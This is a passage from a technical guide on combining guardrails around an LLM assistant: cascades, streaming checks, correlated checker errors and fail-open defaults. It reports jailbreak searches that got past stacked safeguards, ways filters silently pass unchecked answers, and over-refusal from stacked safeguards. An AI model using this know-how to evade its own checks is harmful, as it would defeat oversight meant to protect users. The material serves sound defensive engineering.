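Redrafting also needs a limit, partly because it adds LLM calls. *OSGuard* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer, gives the agent feedback after each block but allows only a fixed number of retries. At the insurer, redrafting every blocked answer once would add about 6,200 LLM calls a day, an increase of 6%, and further rounds would add more.

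A more serious reason is that each new draft is another chance for a violation to slip through. Suppose the LLM misreads a clause and gets the same question wrong every time. If the fact-checking rail catches each wrong draft with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, the probability that one of n drafts gets past it is:

1 − 0.8^n

This is 20% for one draft, 36% for two, 49% for three and 89% for ten. Without a limit, the application would keep redrafting until the rail made a mistake. A rail often gives the same verdict on similar drafts, so the percentage rises more slowly in practice, but one redraft followed by a fallback message is still a sensible limit for the insurer.

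### Cheap checks first

A cascade runs a fast check on every answer and a slower one only on those it flags. This can save a lot of time, since most answers are harmless and, as Kumar and colleagues note, LLM-based guardrails are typically five to ten times slower than classifiers.

The delivery company DoorDash uses a cascade to moderate chat between customers and its couriers. People write these messages, but, like the insurer's answers, they are numerous and nearly all harmless. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025) describes a first version with three layers. A free moderation service with an extremely low threshold cleared about 90% of messages. A fast LLM checked the rest and sent 0.2% of all messages to a slower, more precise LLM. This model scored each message from 0 to 5 for profanity, threats and sexual content. If a customer's message scored at least 4 in two of these categories, the courier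 could cancel the order.

After several months, DoorDash had about ten million data points, which it used to train its own model to replace the first two layers. This model now handles 99.8% of messages without help. It usually responds in under 0.3 seconds, while a flagged message can take up to three seconds. Even if cleared messages took 0.3 seconds and flagged ones took three, the average would be only about 0.31 seconds. Pereira's 2026 talk, also titled *SafeChat*, describes how DoorDash extended this design into a general moderation platform that lets staff test new rules against past data.

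DoorDash also adjusts its response to the offence. It can block a single message, let either party cancel the delivery at no cost, cut off contact between them, or send a severe case to a human reviewer, who may suspend the account. Pereira reports that the number of less serious incidents has halved since the launch. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the company may have contributed.

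### What the first stage clears

A cascade can't catch a violation that its cheap check has cleared, because the costly check never receives it. The catch rate of the whole is therefore:

catch rate of cascade = share of violations flagged by first check × share of those caught by second check

Suppose the insurer puts a small classifier in front of its expensive harm checker. The classifier flags 98% of harmful answers and 10% of the others, and the harm checker then catches 90% of the harmful answers it receives. The cascade catches 88.2%, or about 176 harmful answers a day instead of 180, but the harm checker reads only about 10,000 answers instead of 100,000. If the classifier flagged only 80% of harmful answers, the cascade could catch at most 160 a day, however good the harm checker was.

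The first threshold should therefore be very low, as it was at DoorDash. Anthropic says the first stage of its own cascade can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because a flag leads to a closer check rather than a refusal. The insurer should also send a random sample of cleared answers to the closer check. In this example the classifier clears only four harmful answers a day, so a 1% sample would contain one about every 25 days. That is too few to measure the miss rate precisely, but enough to reveal when the first stage has stopped working properly.

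### A cascade inside an AI company

Anthropic built its cascade to stop people from getting Claude's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced separate checks on the input and output with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the question. This worked better but took 50% more compute, so they put a smaller classifier in front of it, which passed about 10% of traffic on to the larger one.

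The smaller classifier still accounted for about 77% of the total cost, because it had to read everything. In the final system, a linear probe takes its place. The probe is a simple formula applied to the internal activations that Claude produces anyway while writing, so running it costs almost nothing. It escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combines both raw scores:

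z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives a score of 2 and the classifier gives −1, the combined score is 0.65. On this scale, 0 means a probability of 50%, so 0.65 means about 66%. For all other exchanges, the probe's score alone determines the verdict.

| System | Compute, relative to the earlier system | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 test queries | Real queries refused |
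|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 28% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The savings are clear, but the security ranking is less certain. The testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the earlier system and two, five and one in the three newer ones. Differences between such small counts can easily be due to chance. The final system's refusal rate comes from a month of running alongside real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

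A cascade can also be less accurate than running both checkers on every answer. Rathmayr and colleagues sent only uncertain answers to their second checker, whose score then replaced the first. This gave a lower F1 than averaging both scores for every answer, and a better threshold would not have made up the difference. Anthropic's formula keeps the first score in the final sum, which seems better when the two checkers detect different problems.

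The insurer can't read the activations of a closed model that it rents from another company, but it could use a small text classifier as the first stage of the content-safety rail. A similar first stage is harder to build for the fact-checking rail, because an invented limit of €150 looks as harmless as the real limit of €100.

### In sequence or in parallel

Suppose the insurer's content-safety check takes 120 milliseconds, the fact check 350 and the topic check 150. Running them one after another adds 620 milliseconds to every answer, while running them in parallel adds 350, the time of the slowest check.

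Running the rails in sequence lets the application stop at the first rejection, but this would rarely save anything because about 94% of the insurer's answers pass all three. The application can also stop early when the rails run in parallel. If the content-safety rail rejects an answer after 120 milliseconds and its refusal takes precedence, the application doesn't need to wait for the others. It must wait for every verdict before it delivers an answer, so it needs a rule for checks that never finish.

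Parallel checks can take longer than the slowest one if they compete for the same hardware. Rathmayr and colleagues found that running two detectors at once took 1.33 times as long as the slower detector. At that ratio the insurer's checks would take about 470 milliseconds, still less than running them in sequence. NVIDIA recommends parallel execution for rails that spend most of their time waiting for another service, such as a hosted guard model, and advises against it for rails that keep the local processor busy. A company that hosts all the models in NVIDIA's sample setup, an LLM and three guard models, needs at least four high-end graphics processors.

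Rails that change the text shouldn't run in parallel with rails that check it. NVIDIA warns that altering the input during parallel execution can produce different results depending on which rail finishes first. The same problem can arise with answers. If one rail removes a stranger's phone number while another is checking the original draft, the verdict applies to text the customer never receives. The insurer should redact the answer first, then run the three checks in parallel on the redacted text.

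### Checking an answer while the LLM writes it

Many chatbots stream their answers, showing the text as the LLM produces it. This makes an assistant feel much faster. In an example from NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output*, the first text appeared after about half a second instead of nearly four. But with streaming, the rails have to check an answer before it is finished.

NVIDIA's toolkit divides the stream into chunks and runs the output rails on each one. According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, the current defaults are:

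```
rails:
  output:
    streaming:
      enabled: False
      chunk_size: 200
      context_size: 50
      stream_first: True
```

Streaming with output rails is therefore off until the developer enables it. Each chunk then has 200 tokens, and the rails also receive the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk. For the second chunk, the rails check tokens 151 to 400, while the customer receives only 201 to 400. This overlap helps the rails detect a violation that spans two consecutive chunks, but not one that depends on something the assistant wrote 300 tokens earlier.

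NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* suggests chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, such as detecting unsupported claims. Chunks of 128 tokens reduce the delay, but the rails are more likely to miss violations that span several chunks.

Cutting the answer by sentence avoids breaking a statement in half. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks the answer so far for harm at the end of each sentence, while the LLM writes the next one into a hidden buffer. The user receives a sentence only after it passes. In a simulation with 16 short chunks per answer and 36 milliseconds per check, pausing the LLM for every check added 576 milliseconds. Checking during generation added 36 milliseconds, because the user had to wait only for the last check.

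This works as long as each check finishes before the LLM has written the next chunk:

tokens per chunk / tokens per second ≥ duration of check

At 320 tokens a second, the LLM in the simulation was slightly too fast for the checker, and the added delay rose to about 100 milliseconds. If the insurer's LLM writes 50 tokens a second, a 350-millisecond check can finish while the LLM writes any sentence of at least 18 tokens.

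Frequent checks also mean more false alarms. If each check wrongly blocks 0.5% of acceptable text and the errors are independent, an answer with 16 checks has a 7.7% chance of a wrong block. Guard models trained on complete answers can have a much higher false alarm rate on partial ones. Yu and colleagues had Qwen3Guard-8B judge safe answers repeatedly as they grew longer, and it flagged between 5% and 45% of them at some point, depending on the benchmark. The 45% came from the researchers' own benchmark, where the same model had an F1 of 95.3% on complete answers. Their own checker, trained on partial answers, wrongly flagged an average of 7.4% of safe answers across five benchmarks and detected 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences.

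Another way to reduce false alarms is to wait for more evidence. Li, Sheng and colleagues' monitor scores every token and stops the answer only after a set number of harmful ones. Raising that number reduces wrong stops but lets more harmful text through first. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) instead trains a guard model to forecast whether an answer is likely to become harmful, so that it can intervene earlier.

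### Holding text back or retracting it

The `stream_first` setting determines whether customers can see text that the rails later block. If it is `True`, each chunk goes out before the rails check it. If a rail then blocks a chunk, the toolkit ends the stream with a machine-readable error message. The developer has to write the code that removes the text from the screen and replaces it. If the setting is `False`, customers see only text that has passed the checks, but they have to wait for it.

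The default works poorly for short answers. A typical answer from the insurer's assistant might have 150 tokens, which is less than one chunk, so the customer would see all of it before any rail had checked it. Changing only `stream_first` to `False` would remove the benefit of streaming, because the application would hold back the entire answer. At 50 tokens a second, the text would appear after 3.35 seconds, including the checks. If each chunk were a 20-token sentence, the first sentence would appear after 0.75 seconds.

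Retracting text also doesn't fully solve the problem, because the customer may have already read it or taken a screenshot, or a screen reader may have spoken it aloud. Microsoft (2023) warned of this when it introduced an Azure OpenAI filter that ran alongside the stream. The filter's signal arrived late, so users could see some harmful content before it was flagged. Microsoft initially offered the feature only to approved customers.

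The insurer could use both methods. It should hold back text until the harm check has finished, since that takes only 120 milliseconds and a harmful answer does damage as soon as someone reads it. It can show an off-topic restaurant tip and retract it later, because the tip is harmless enough.

### Claims that aren't finished yet

The fact-checking rail gains the least from checking text early, because it has no complete claim to compare with the documents until the sentence ends. "The policy pays up to €150" may turn out to be wrong, but it is right if it continues with "in total for luggage". Even a sentence that seems finished can depend on what comes next, as when "Your policy covers strikes" is followed by "unless the union announced the strike before you booked".

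Speed is a further obstacle. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) argues that systems that extract each claim, search for evidence and verify it are too slow and expensive to run during generation. It proposes a faster detector that looks for made-up names and other details by labelling tokens as the LLM writes them. The detector doesn't consult any documents, so it can't replace a comparison with the clause on hotel costs in the insurer's policy wordings.

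Even a quick detector can be too late if the text goes straight to the screen. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) measures how many tokens are output between the start of an invented passage and the alarm, and notes that with a delay of ten tokens the reader has already seen a false claim. The wrong hotel limit takes fewer than ten tokens, so the reader would see it before the alarm.

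For answers about cover, the insurer should therefore hold back each sentence until its fact check has finished. If the fourth sentence fails, the application can have the LLM rewrite only that one, because the first three have already passed. The check for missing exclusions still has to wait for the complete answer. Until that check finishes, the application should show that the message is unfinished, so that the customer doesn't leave to book a hotel. If the exclusion for strikes announced before the booking is missing, the application can add it in a final sentence.

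## How much a second checker helps when errors overlap

The insurer's topic-control rail also catches 70% of harmful answers, so it can stop some that the content-safety rail misses. The estimate that a veto rule stops 844 violations a day assumed that the two rails miss harmful answers independently. If they tend to miss the same ones, the topic-control rail will catch fewer of the answers that get past the content-safety rail.

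### The joint miss rate

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use a formula for the share of violations that get past two safeguards checking the same input:

joint miss rate = p_1 × p_2 + ρ × √(p_1(1 − p_1) × p_2(1 − p_2))

- p_1 is the miss rate of one checker, here 10% for the content-safety rail.
- p_2 is the miss rate of the other, here 30% for the topic-control rail on harmful answers.
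- p_1 × p_2 is the joint miss rate if the two checkers err independently.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between their misses. It is zero if the misses are independent, positive if the checkers miss the same answers more often than chance would produce, and negative if they do so less often.
- p(1 − p) is the variance of a checker's misses. The square root combines the two variances and turns ρ into a share of violations.

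The content-safety rail misses 10% of the insurer's 200 harmful answers a day, so 20 pass it. The second rail misses 30%. If the two rails' errors are independent, the joint miss rate is 0.10 × 0.30 = 3%, and 6 answers pass both. If the errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.3, the joint miss rate rises by 0.3 × √(0.09 × 0.21) = 0.3 × 0.137, or 4.1 percentage points, to 7.1%, and about 14 answers pass both.

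| Correlation ρ (invented figures) | Harmful answers that pass both rails | Extra catches by the topic-control rail |
|---|---|---|
| −0.22, the lowest possible | 0 | 20 |
| 0 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.3 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.51, the highest possible | 20 | 0 |

A correlation of 0.3 removes more than half of the backup's value. It is high for this pair because ρ can't exceed about 0.51. Only 20 answers pass the content-safety rail, so at most 20 can pass both. The joint miss rate therefore can't exceed 10%, which makes the maximum ρ (0.10 − 0.03) / 0.137.

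Because this ceiling depends on the two miss rates, comparing ρ between pairs of rails can be misleading. A rail's catch rate on the harmful answers the other rail missed is easier to interpret. At ρ = 0.3, the topic-control rail catches 70% of all harmful answers but only 29% of those the content-safety rail misses.

One advantage of overlap is that two rails annoy fewer customers when they wrongly block the same good answers. Together, the content-safety and topic-control rails block about 2,465 acceptable answers a day if their false blocks are independent, and about 2,170 if the false blocks have a correlation of 0.3.

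### Why two checkers miss the same answers

Some answers are hard for any checker. Suppose 40 of the 200 harmful answers give advice on false insurance claims, which is on topic and often sounds helpful. Both rails miss many of these 40 answers and few of the rest, and their errors are independent within each group.

| Harmful answers (invented figures) | Number | Content-safety rail misses | Topic-control rail misses | Both miss |
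|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on false claims | 40 | 16 | 30 | 12 |
| Everything else | 160 | 4 | 30 | 0.75 |
| Total | 200 | 20 | 60 | 12.75 |

The overall miss rates are still 10% and 30%, but about 13 answers pass both rails instead of 6. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee described this effect for software in 1985. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies their model to AI systems that write, defend and test code. In terms of two rails, the model is:

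joint miss rate = average of m_1(x) × average of m_2(x) + Cov(m_1(x), m_2(x))

Here m_1(x) and m_2(x) are the probabilities that the first and second rails miss answer x. Their covariance, Cov, is positive if the answers one rail is more likely to miss also tend to be the ones the other is more likely to miss. In the table it is 3.4 percentage points, which accounts for the extra seven answers.

The covariance can also be negative. Ghanem credits Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller with showing in 1989 that software versions built by deliberately different methods can in principle do better than independent ones. Suppose the content-safety rail's 20 misses were all invented medication schedules. The topic-control rail forbids medical advice and might stop 19 of them, so one harmful answer would get past both.

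Checkers can also share errors because of how developers built or configured them. Two guard models trained on the same public collections of harmful text may both detect insurance fraud poorly if those collections contain few examples of it. A shared base model has a similar effect, even when different companies sell the checkers. For example, NVIDIA's llama-3.1-nemoguard-8b topic model and Meta's Llama Guard both come from the Llama family.

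Some shared errors come from the application itself. Retrieved passages can change a guard model's verdict, so sending the same passages to two guard models may mislead both. Two fact-checkers will both approve a hotel limit of €150 if the insurer gives them the same outdated clause stating that limit. If the guard models' written policy doesn't mention fraud, even very different models that follow it can all pass advice on padding a baggage claim.

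### Programs that failed together

Engineers who build safety-critical software faced the problem of overlapping errors decades ago. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification, and a voting system takes the majority output. The combined system should be very reliable if the programs fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decided whether radar data justified launching an interceptor missile. They worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases.

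Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If their failures had been independent, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed on two of the cases.

A common education didn't explain this, because every shared fault the researchers identified involved programs from both universities. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from the University of California also failed each time. If the two had failed independently, they would have failed together 0.3 times on average. Some programmers had made the same geometry mistake. They checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees.

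Knight and Leveson concluded only that redundancy might bring less reliability than the theory of independent failures predicts. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) report a similar result for AI-written programs. They gave the same specification to 23 models, using five coding tools and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million test cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

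Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But the benefit depended mostly on which programs were grouped. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. The other 5,452 must therefore have averaged about 416 failures, slightly more than the average single program. Only 429 cases had any joint failure, so most of these groups probably contained at least two programs with the same fault.

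The two studies disagree about the cause. Knight and Leveson thought the specification did not cause the common faults they examined, because they had corrected it after an earlier experiment. Ron and colleagues used the same document and traced most errors to parts of it that were ambiguous or especially hard. A topic policy or list of harms usually gets much less scrutiny than that specification did, so the insurer should suspect its own policy or list when two rails miss the same answer.

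### Language models repeat each other's mistakes

The rate at which two checkers agree is a poor measure of how much their errors overlap. Two independent checkers that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of cases by chance. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures agreement beyond what the models' accuracy would produce. It reports that popular models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Replacing both of the insurer's checkers with stronger models could therefore reduce misses while increasing the share that overlap.

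A checker can also resemble the assistant whose answers it judges. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the free-text answers of other models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). This is a reason to avoid checking an assistant with a model closely related to the one it runs on.

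Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured overlap among nine LLMs from seven families on textual entailment, the task behind fact-checking rails. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

At this correlation, nine judges count as about 2.2 independent votes, two count as 1.4, and no number of judges would count as more than 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On another dataset, the panel scored 77.7% and the best judge 84.2%. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy hardly helped.

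The correlation may be lower on the insurer's answers. Kohli's test deliberately included sentences on which human readers disagreed, and the correct label was the one most of 100 people chose. Some of the errors may also be harmless for a rail that treats contradicted and unmentioned claims alike.

Still, 0.39 is a reasonable trial value for the correlation between two fact-checkers' misses. The insurer's current fact-checker misses 120 of 600 unsupported answers a day. Adding an equally good one with independent errors would reduce this to 24, but with a correlation of 0.39, 62 would still get through. If the false blocks overlapped to the same degree, the second checker would also block about 1,750 more good answers a day, or 30 for each additional unsupported answer it caught.

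### Seven safeguards around two open models

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured overlap among safeguards directly. They placed seven around two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, and ran automated searches for prompts that would make the models comply with 100 harmful requests. They ran the main search three times for each safeguard.

One safeguard was a guard model that checked both prompts and answers. Two were probes that read the protected model's internal activations, and two were filters that looked for statistically unusual text. Another was a system prompt that encouraged refusals. The last, a "perturbation aggregator", sent the protected model several slightly altered copies of each prompt and followed the majority of its responses.

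With no safeguard, the search succeeded against Vicuna in 74% of attempts. The guard model cut this to 3%, and the aggregator cut it to 65%. The other five safeguards made no clear difference.

Some requests are easier to get through than others, so two searches tend to succeed on the same requests even without safeguards. To measure this baseline, the researchers compared repeated searches with no safeguard in place and found an average correlation of 0.62 between the requests on which they succeeded. Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. No pair exceeded the baseline by more than 0.026, too little to distinguish from chance. The difficulty of the requests accounted for 71% of the correlation among those pairs.

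This result means the experiment couldn't attribute the safeguards' common failures to any particular combination of them, not that the safeguards erred independently. These correlations also apply to requests rather than prompts, because each search tailored its prompts to one safeguard.

When the researchers gave all seven safeguards the same 800 prompts, four of them each blocked between 0 and 30 and otherwise left Vicuna's response unchanged. Two of these four blocked nothing, so their misses overlapped completely, as they would if neither safeguard were there. Before worrying about overlap, a developer should check that the second checker blocks anything at all.

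The researchers also combined safeguards into stacks and searched for prompts that would get past each whole stack. The table compares the results for Vicuna with a prediction from tests of each safeguard alone. The prediction is the share of attempts in which every safeguard in the stack failed.

| Stack | Predicted | Strongest member alone | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two text filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
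| Two probes | 67% | 73% | 75% |
| Probe and refusal prompt | 67% | 73% | 76% |
| Text filter and aggregator | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| Six safeguards, no guard model | 47% | 65% | 57% |
| All seven | 2% | 3% | 2% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member. The six-member stack did better than its strongest member, but the improvement was less than half of what was predicted. With the guard model included, so few attempts succeeded that the test couldn't show whether the other six safeguards added anything.

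The guard model's result depended heavily on the search method. A different method, which tried only a thirtieth as many prompts, got past the guard model in 19% of attempts, barely less than its 22% success rate with no safeguard. Part of the reason may be that each search against a safeguard started from prompts that had worked without one and continued from there.

Stacking also made Vicuna refuse far more harmless prompts. The model by itself refused 8 of 100. When the researchers tested the seven safeguards separately, 60 of the prompts were refused with at least one of them. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had caused the model to refuse. On another 400 harmless prompts, it refused 398. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to interactions among the safeguards. The refusal prompt and the aggregator both change what the model writes, which alters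 the activations that the probes read.

Llama-2 refused so readily that most of these comparisons were uninformative. The six-member stack let through 6.3% of attempts, more than the predicted 1.3% and the 5.3% that its best member let through alone. The full stack let nothing through, but it also refused every harmless prompt.

The study gives reason not to multiply miss rates, but it offers little evidence about stacks of specialised output rails, because only one of its seven safeguards, the guard model, judged finished answers. The others inspected the prompt, read the model's activations or changed how it produced its answer. The insurer's three rails all check the same draft without changing it, so they can't interfere with one another and cause extra refusals unless the application redrafts or redacts the text.

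Most of the insurer's violations are also unintentional mistakes by the assistant, such as stating the wrong hotel limit, and these don't change in response to the checker. But a customer who deliberately seeks help with fraud may keep rephrasing the request until an answer gets past every rail. For such customers, the formula with a fixed ρ is likely to overestimate how much a second checker helps.

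### Mixed groups of models

Two other studies tested whether checkers work better together when they are different models. In *HeteroGuard*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) had groups of three small LLMs judge answers to 5,000 prompts and took the majority verdict. They compared 20 mixed groups with a group of three copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the median for the mixed groups.

| Model that wrote the answers | Harmful answers caught, mixed group | Harmful answers caught, three copies | Safe answers flagged, mixed group | Safe answers flagged, three copies |
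|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 43.6% | 49.6% | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| GLM-4-32B | 41.4% | 51.4% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| phi-4 | 21.6% | 30.6% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.5% | 37.9% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.2% | 36.6% | 12.9% | 4.8% |

In every row, the group that caught more harmful answers also flagged more safe ones. Moving a threshold could have a similar effect, so these figures can't show that variety improved the judgements. The difference may also be due to something particular to Llama, so a fairer test would add three copies of each of the other judges. The labels treated as correct came from a large Qwen model, so any mistake it shared with the Qwen judge would count as a correct verdict.

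One example shows how copies of the same model fail together. An assistant wrote a story in which a boy cries and begs while girls laugh at him. The reference model labelled it harmful, but all three copies of Llama passed it. In a mixed group, Llama passed the story again, but Qwen and Gemma outvoted it.

In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), Le, Goh and Tang of Singapore's Government Technology Agency tested five LLM judges on 770 harmless prompts from the country's public-service chatbots and 159 machine-written attacks. They tested each judge separately, then combined the judges' scores in groups of two, three and four. Only four of the ten pairs beat the better of their two judges. Two of the ten groups of three beat the best pair within them, and none of the five groups of four beat the best group of three within it.

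The best single judge, GPT-5.1, had an F1 of 88.0%. Adding GPT-5 mini raised this to 89.6%, and adding Claude Haiku 4.5 as well raised it to 90.1%. Both models in the best pair came from the same developer. Combining Claude Haiku with either of two Gemini models gave a lower score than Claude Haiku alone.

Adding a weaker judge sometimes helped more than adding a stronger one. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had the lowest score of the five judges by itself, but adding it to the two GPT models raised their F1 by 0.25 points, while adding the stronger Gemini 3 Flash lowered it by 0.79. With only 159 attacks, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The judges also checked prompts rather than answers, so the insurer can't assume that the same combinations would work for its output rails.

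### Choosing the second checker

The insurer should judge a second checker by how many of the first one's misses it catches. Suppose the insurer wants to stop more of the 20 harmful answers that pass the content-safety rail each day, and considers two extra checkers, A and B. Each wrongly blocks 1% of acceptable answers, and these false blocks don't overlap with the existing ones. The insurer could also lower the existing rail's threshold, as in the earlier example.

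| Option (invented figures) | Catch rate on all harmful answers | Caught among the 20 misses | Extra good answers blocked | Good answers blocked per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add checker A | 90% | 6 | 990 | 165 |
| Add checker B | 50% | 12 | 990 | 83 |
| Lower the threshold | 97% | 14 | 1,485 | 106 |

Checker A is the worst option here, even though it scores much better than B on a benchmark. Lowering the existing rail's threshold catches more than twice as many of the missed answers as adding A does, blocks fewer good answers per catch, and needs no new model. B blocks the fewest good answers per catch because it is good at detecting the bad answers that the existing rail tends to miss.

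To find a checker like B, the insurer can start by reading the answers that the current rail missed. If many involve fraudulent insurance claims, a small classifier trained on insurance fraud may help more than another general guard model. If the fact-checking rail often passes wrong payment limits, ordinary code can look up the limit for the customer's policy and compare it with the answer. Ghanem expects such fixed, rule-based tools to restore independence for the types of error they cover, because they don't share a language model's tendencies. The code can still be wrong if the table of limits is out of date.

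A second policy can also help if a different person writes it. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier experiment that used three specifications, each in a different language. One person had written all three, so Knight and Leveson considered them independent only in syntax. Rewording the insurer's harm list for another guard model has the same weakness. A claims investigator who starts from real fraud cases is more likely to notice what the list leaves out.

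If the second checker has to be another language model, the Singapore results suggest that its developer is only a rough guide to how much its errors will overlap with the first checker's. Ghanem points out that models from different vendors often learn from overlapping public data. The insurer should find out which base model each product uses and what data it was trained on, and avoid one closely related to either the existing checker or the assistant.

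Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to narrow the field before anyone labels test answers. They gave 38 models the same 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well each pair's replies compress together:

distance = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

C(x) and C(y) are the compressed sizes of two replies, and C(xy) is their size when the software compresses them as one text. If two replies take up 400 and 500 bytes separately and 800 together, the distance is (800 − 400) / 500 = 0.8. Replies that share many patterns compress better together, so their distance is lower. The researchers then corrected for length and for how often each character appears, using copies of the replies with their bytes in random order.

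Pairs of models with a larger corrected distance tended to choose the same wrong answer less often on all ten sets of test questions. The effect was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 after allowing for ability and similarity of meaning. Groups of five models chosen for diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers under majority vote than equally capable groups. The method needs written replies, so it suits general LLMs better than guard models that return only a label. The researchers haven't tested it on safety verdicts.

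The insurer still needs to test a shortlist from any of these methods on its own labelled answers. Ghanem recommends reporting results separately for each type of error, because two checkers that differ on one type may fail together on another. For the insurer, that means counting fraud, medical advice and wrong payment limits separately, and repeating the comparison whenever either checker's model changes.

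## What happens when a rail times out or stops working

The estimates so far assume that every rail returns a verdict on every answer. But a guard model's server can crash, or its verdict can arrive too late. The application then either fails open, sending the unchecked draft to the customer, or fails closed, withholding it. Developers often accept their software's default without noticing that they have made this choice.

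### How a check goes missing

| What goes wrong | What the logs show |
|---|---|
| The checker's service is down | A connection error, or a normal answer containing an error marker |
| The checker takes too long | A timeout, or the same marker |
| The software can't parse the verdict | A parsing error, a pass, or a run of unexplained blocks |
| The verdict lacks the expected field | A pass |
| The answer takes a route without the check | Nothing from that rail |
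| An update changes the checker's behaviour | Normal verdicts in different proportions |

An alarm that counts errors won't detect a missing field, a bypassed route or a silent update, and it can easily miss an outage. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* for Azure OpenAI explains that if the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request still completes without filtering. The application receives the answer with status code 200, which normally means success. The only sign that filtering failed is an error in the `content_filter_results` field, which Microsoft advises developers to check for.

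That advice doesn't always work. henry_coding101 (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Content Filter Result is always content_filter_error*, describes a blocklist for a Cantonese term for wrist-cutting that worked on users' messages but not on answers. The raw response in the forum post has the finish reason "stop", the usual value for a complete answer, and an error message that the contents are not filtered. But the error is in `content_filter_result`, the name used in the October 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* documentation, and `content_filter_results` is empty. Code that follows the current version would have found no error in this response, so the insurer should check both fields.

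When a rail can't parse a guard model's reply, it can either block the answer or let it through. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, version 0.24 of NeMo Guardrails reports an error when it can't parse a content-safety verdict, instead of treating the check as successful. A later patch fixed the parsing of replies from Nemotron 3.5, which suggests that developers should watch for this failure when they switch to a new guard model. A reasoning guard model that runs out of tokens usually causes a block, as in the fact check, and NVIDIA says the toolkit also logs a warning.

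### When a missing verdict counts as a pass

Older versions of NVIDIA's toolkit could also read a missing verdict as permission. In version 0.17, NVIDIA decided whether to block an answer with these two lines:

```
allowed = result.get("allowed", True)
return not allowed
```

The first line reads the field `allowed` from the checker's result and defaults to `True` if the field is missing. This default probably did little harm in a standard setup, because the built-in content-safety check always set the field and raised an error if the developer hadn't configured a guard model. But if a developer had replaced the check with one that named the field `safe` instead, the rail would never have blocked anything. Changing the default to `False` would have made the code fail closed. Mintlify's *Output Rails*, an unofficial copy of the documentation, shows the same default in the Llama Guard rail.

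Custom checks had a similar problem. NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.actions.output_mapping* describes a fallback for checks that didn't define how to interpret their results. The fallback blocked an answer if the result was `False` or a number below 0.5, and allowed everything else. An answer would therefore have passed even if the check returned nothing or the word "unsafe".

Version 0.24 removed this fallback. NVIDIA's *Rail Outcomes* explains that a rail must now explicitly return "allow", "block" or "transform", and the toolkit no longer infers an outcome from a number or a dictionary. Code that still sets its own mapping causes an error, which a developer is much more likely to notice than a rail that passes everything.

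### Routes that skip the check

A working rail may still not receive every answer, often because of streaming. Azure's groundedness check runs only on streamed answers, so if the insurer turned off streaming to hold answers back, it would also turn off this check. On Google's platform, streamed answers are the ones that go unchecked. Its screening service, Model Armor, covers only one way of requesting an answer, which Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* describes as non-streaming. In NVIDIA's toolkit, a rail that rewrites text has no effect on streamed answers, so a phone number it should have removed would reach the customer.

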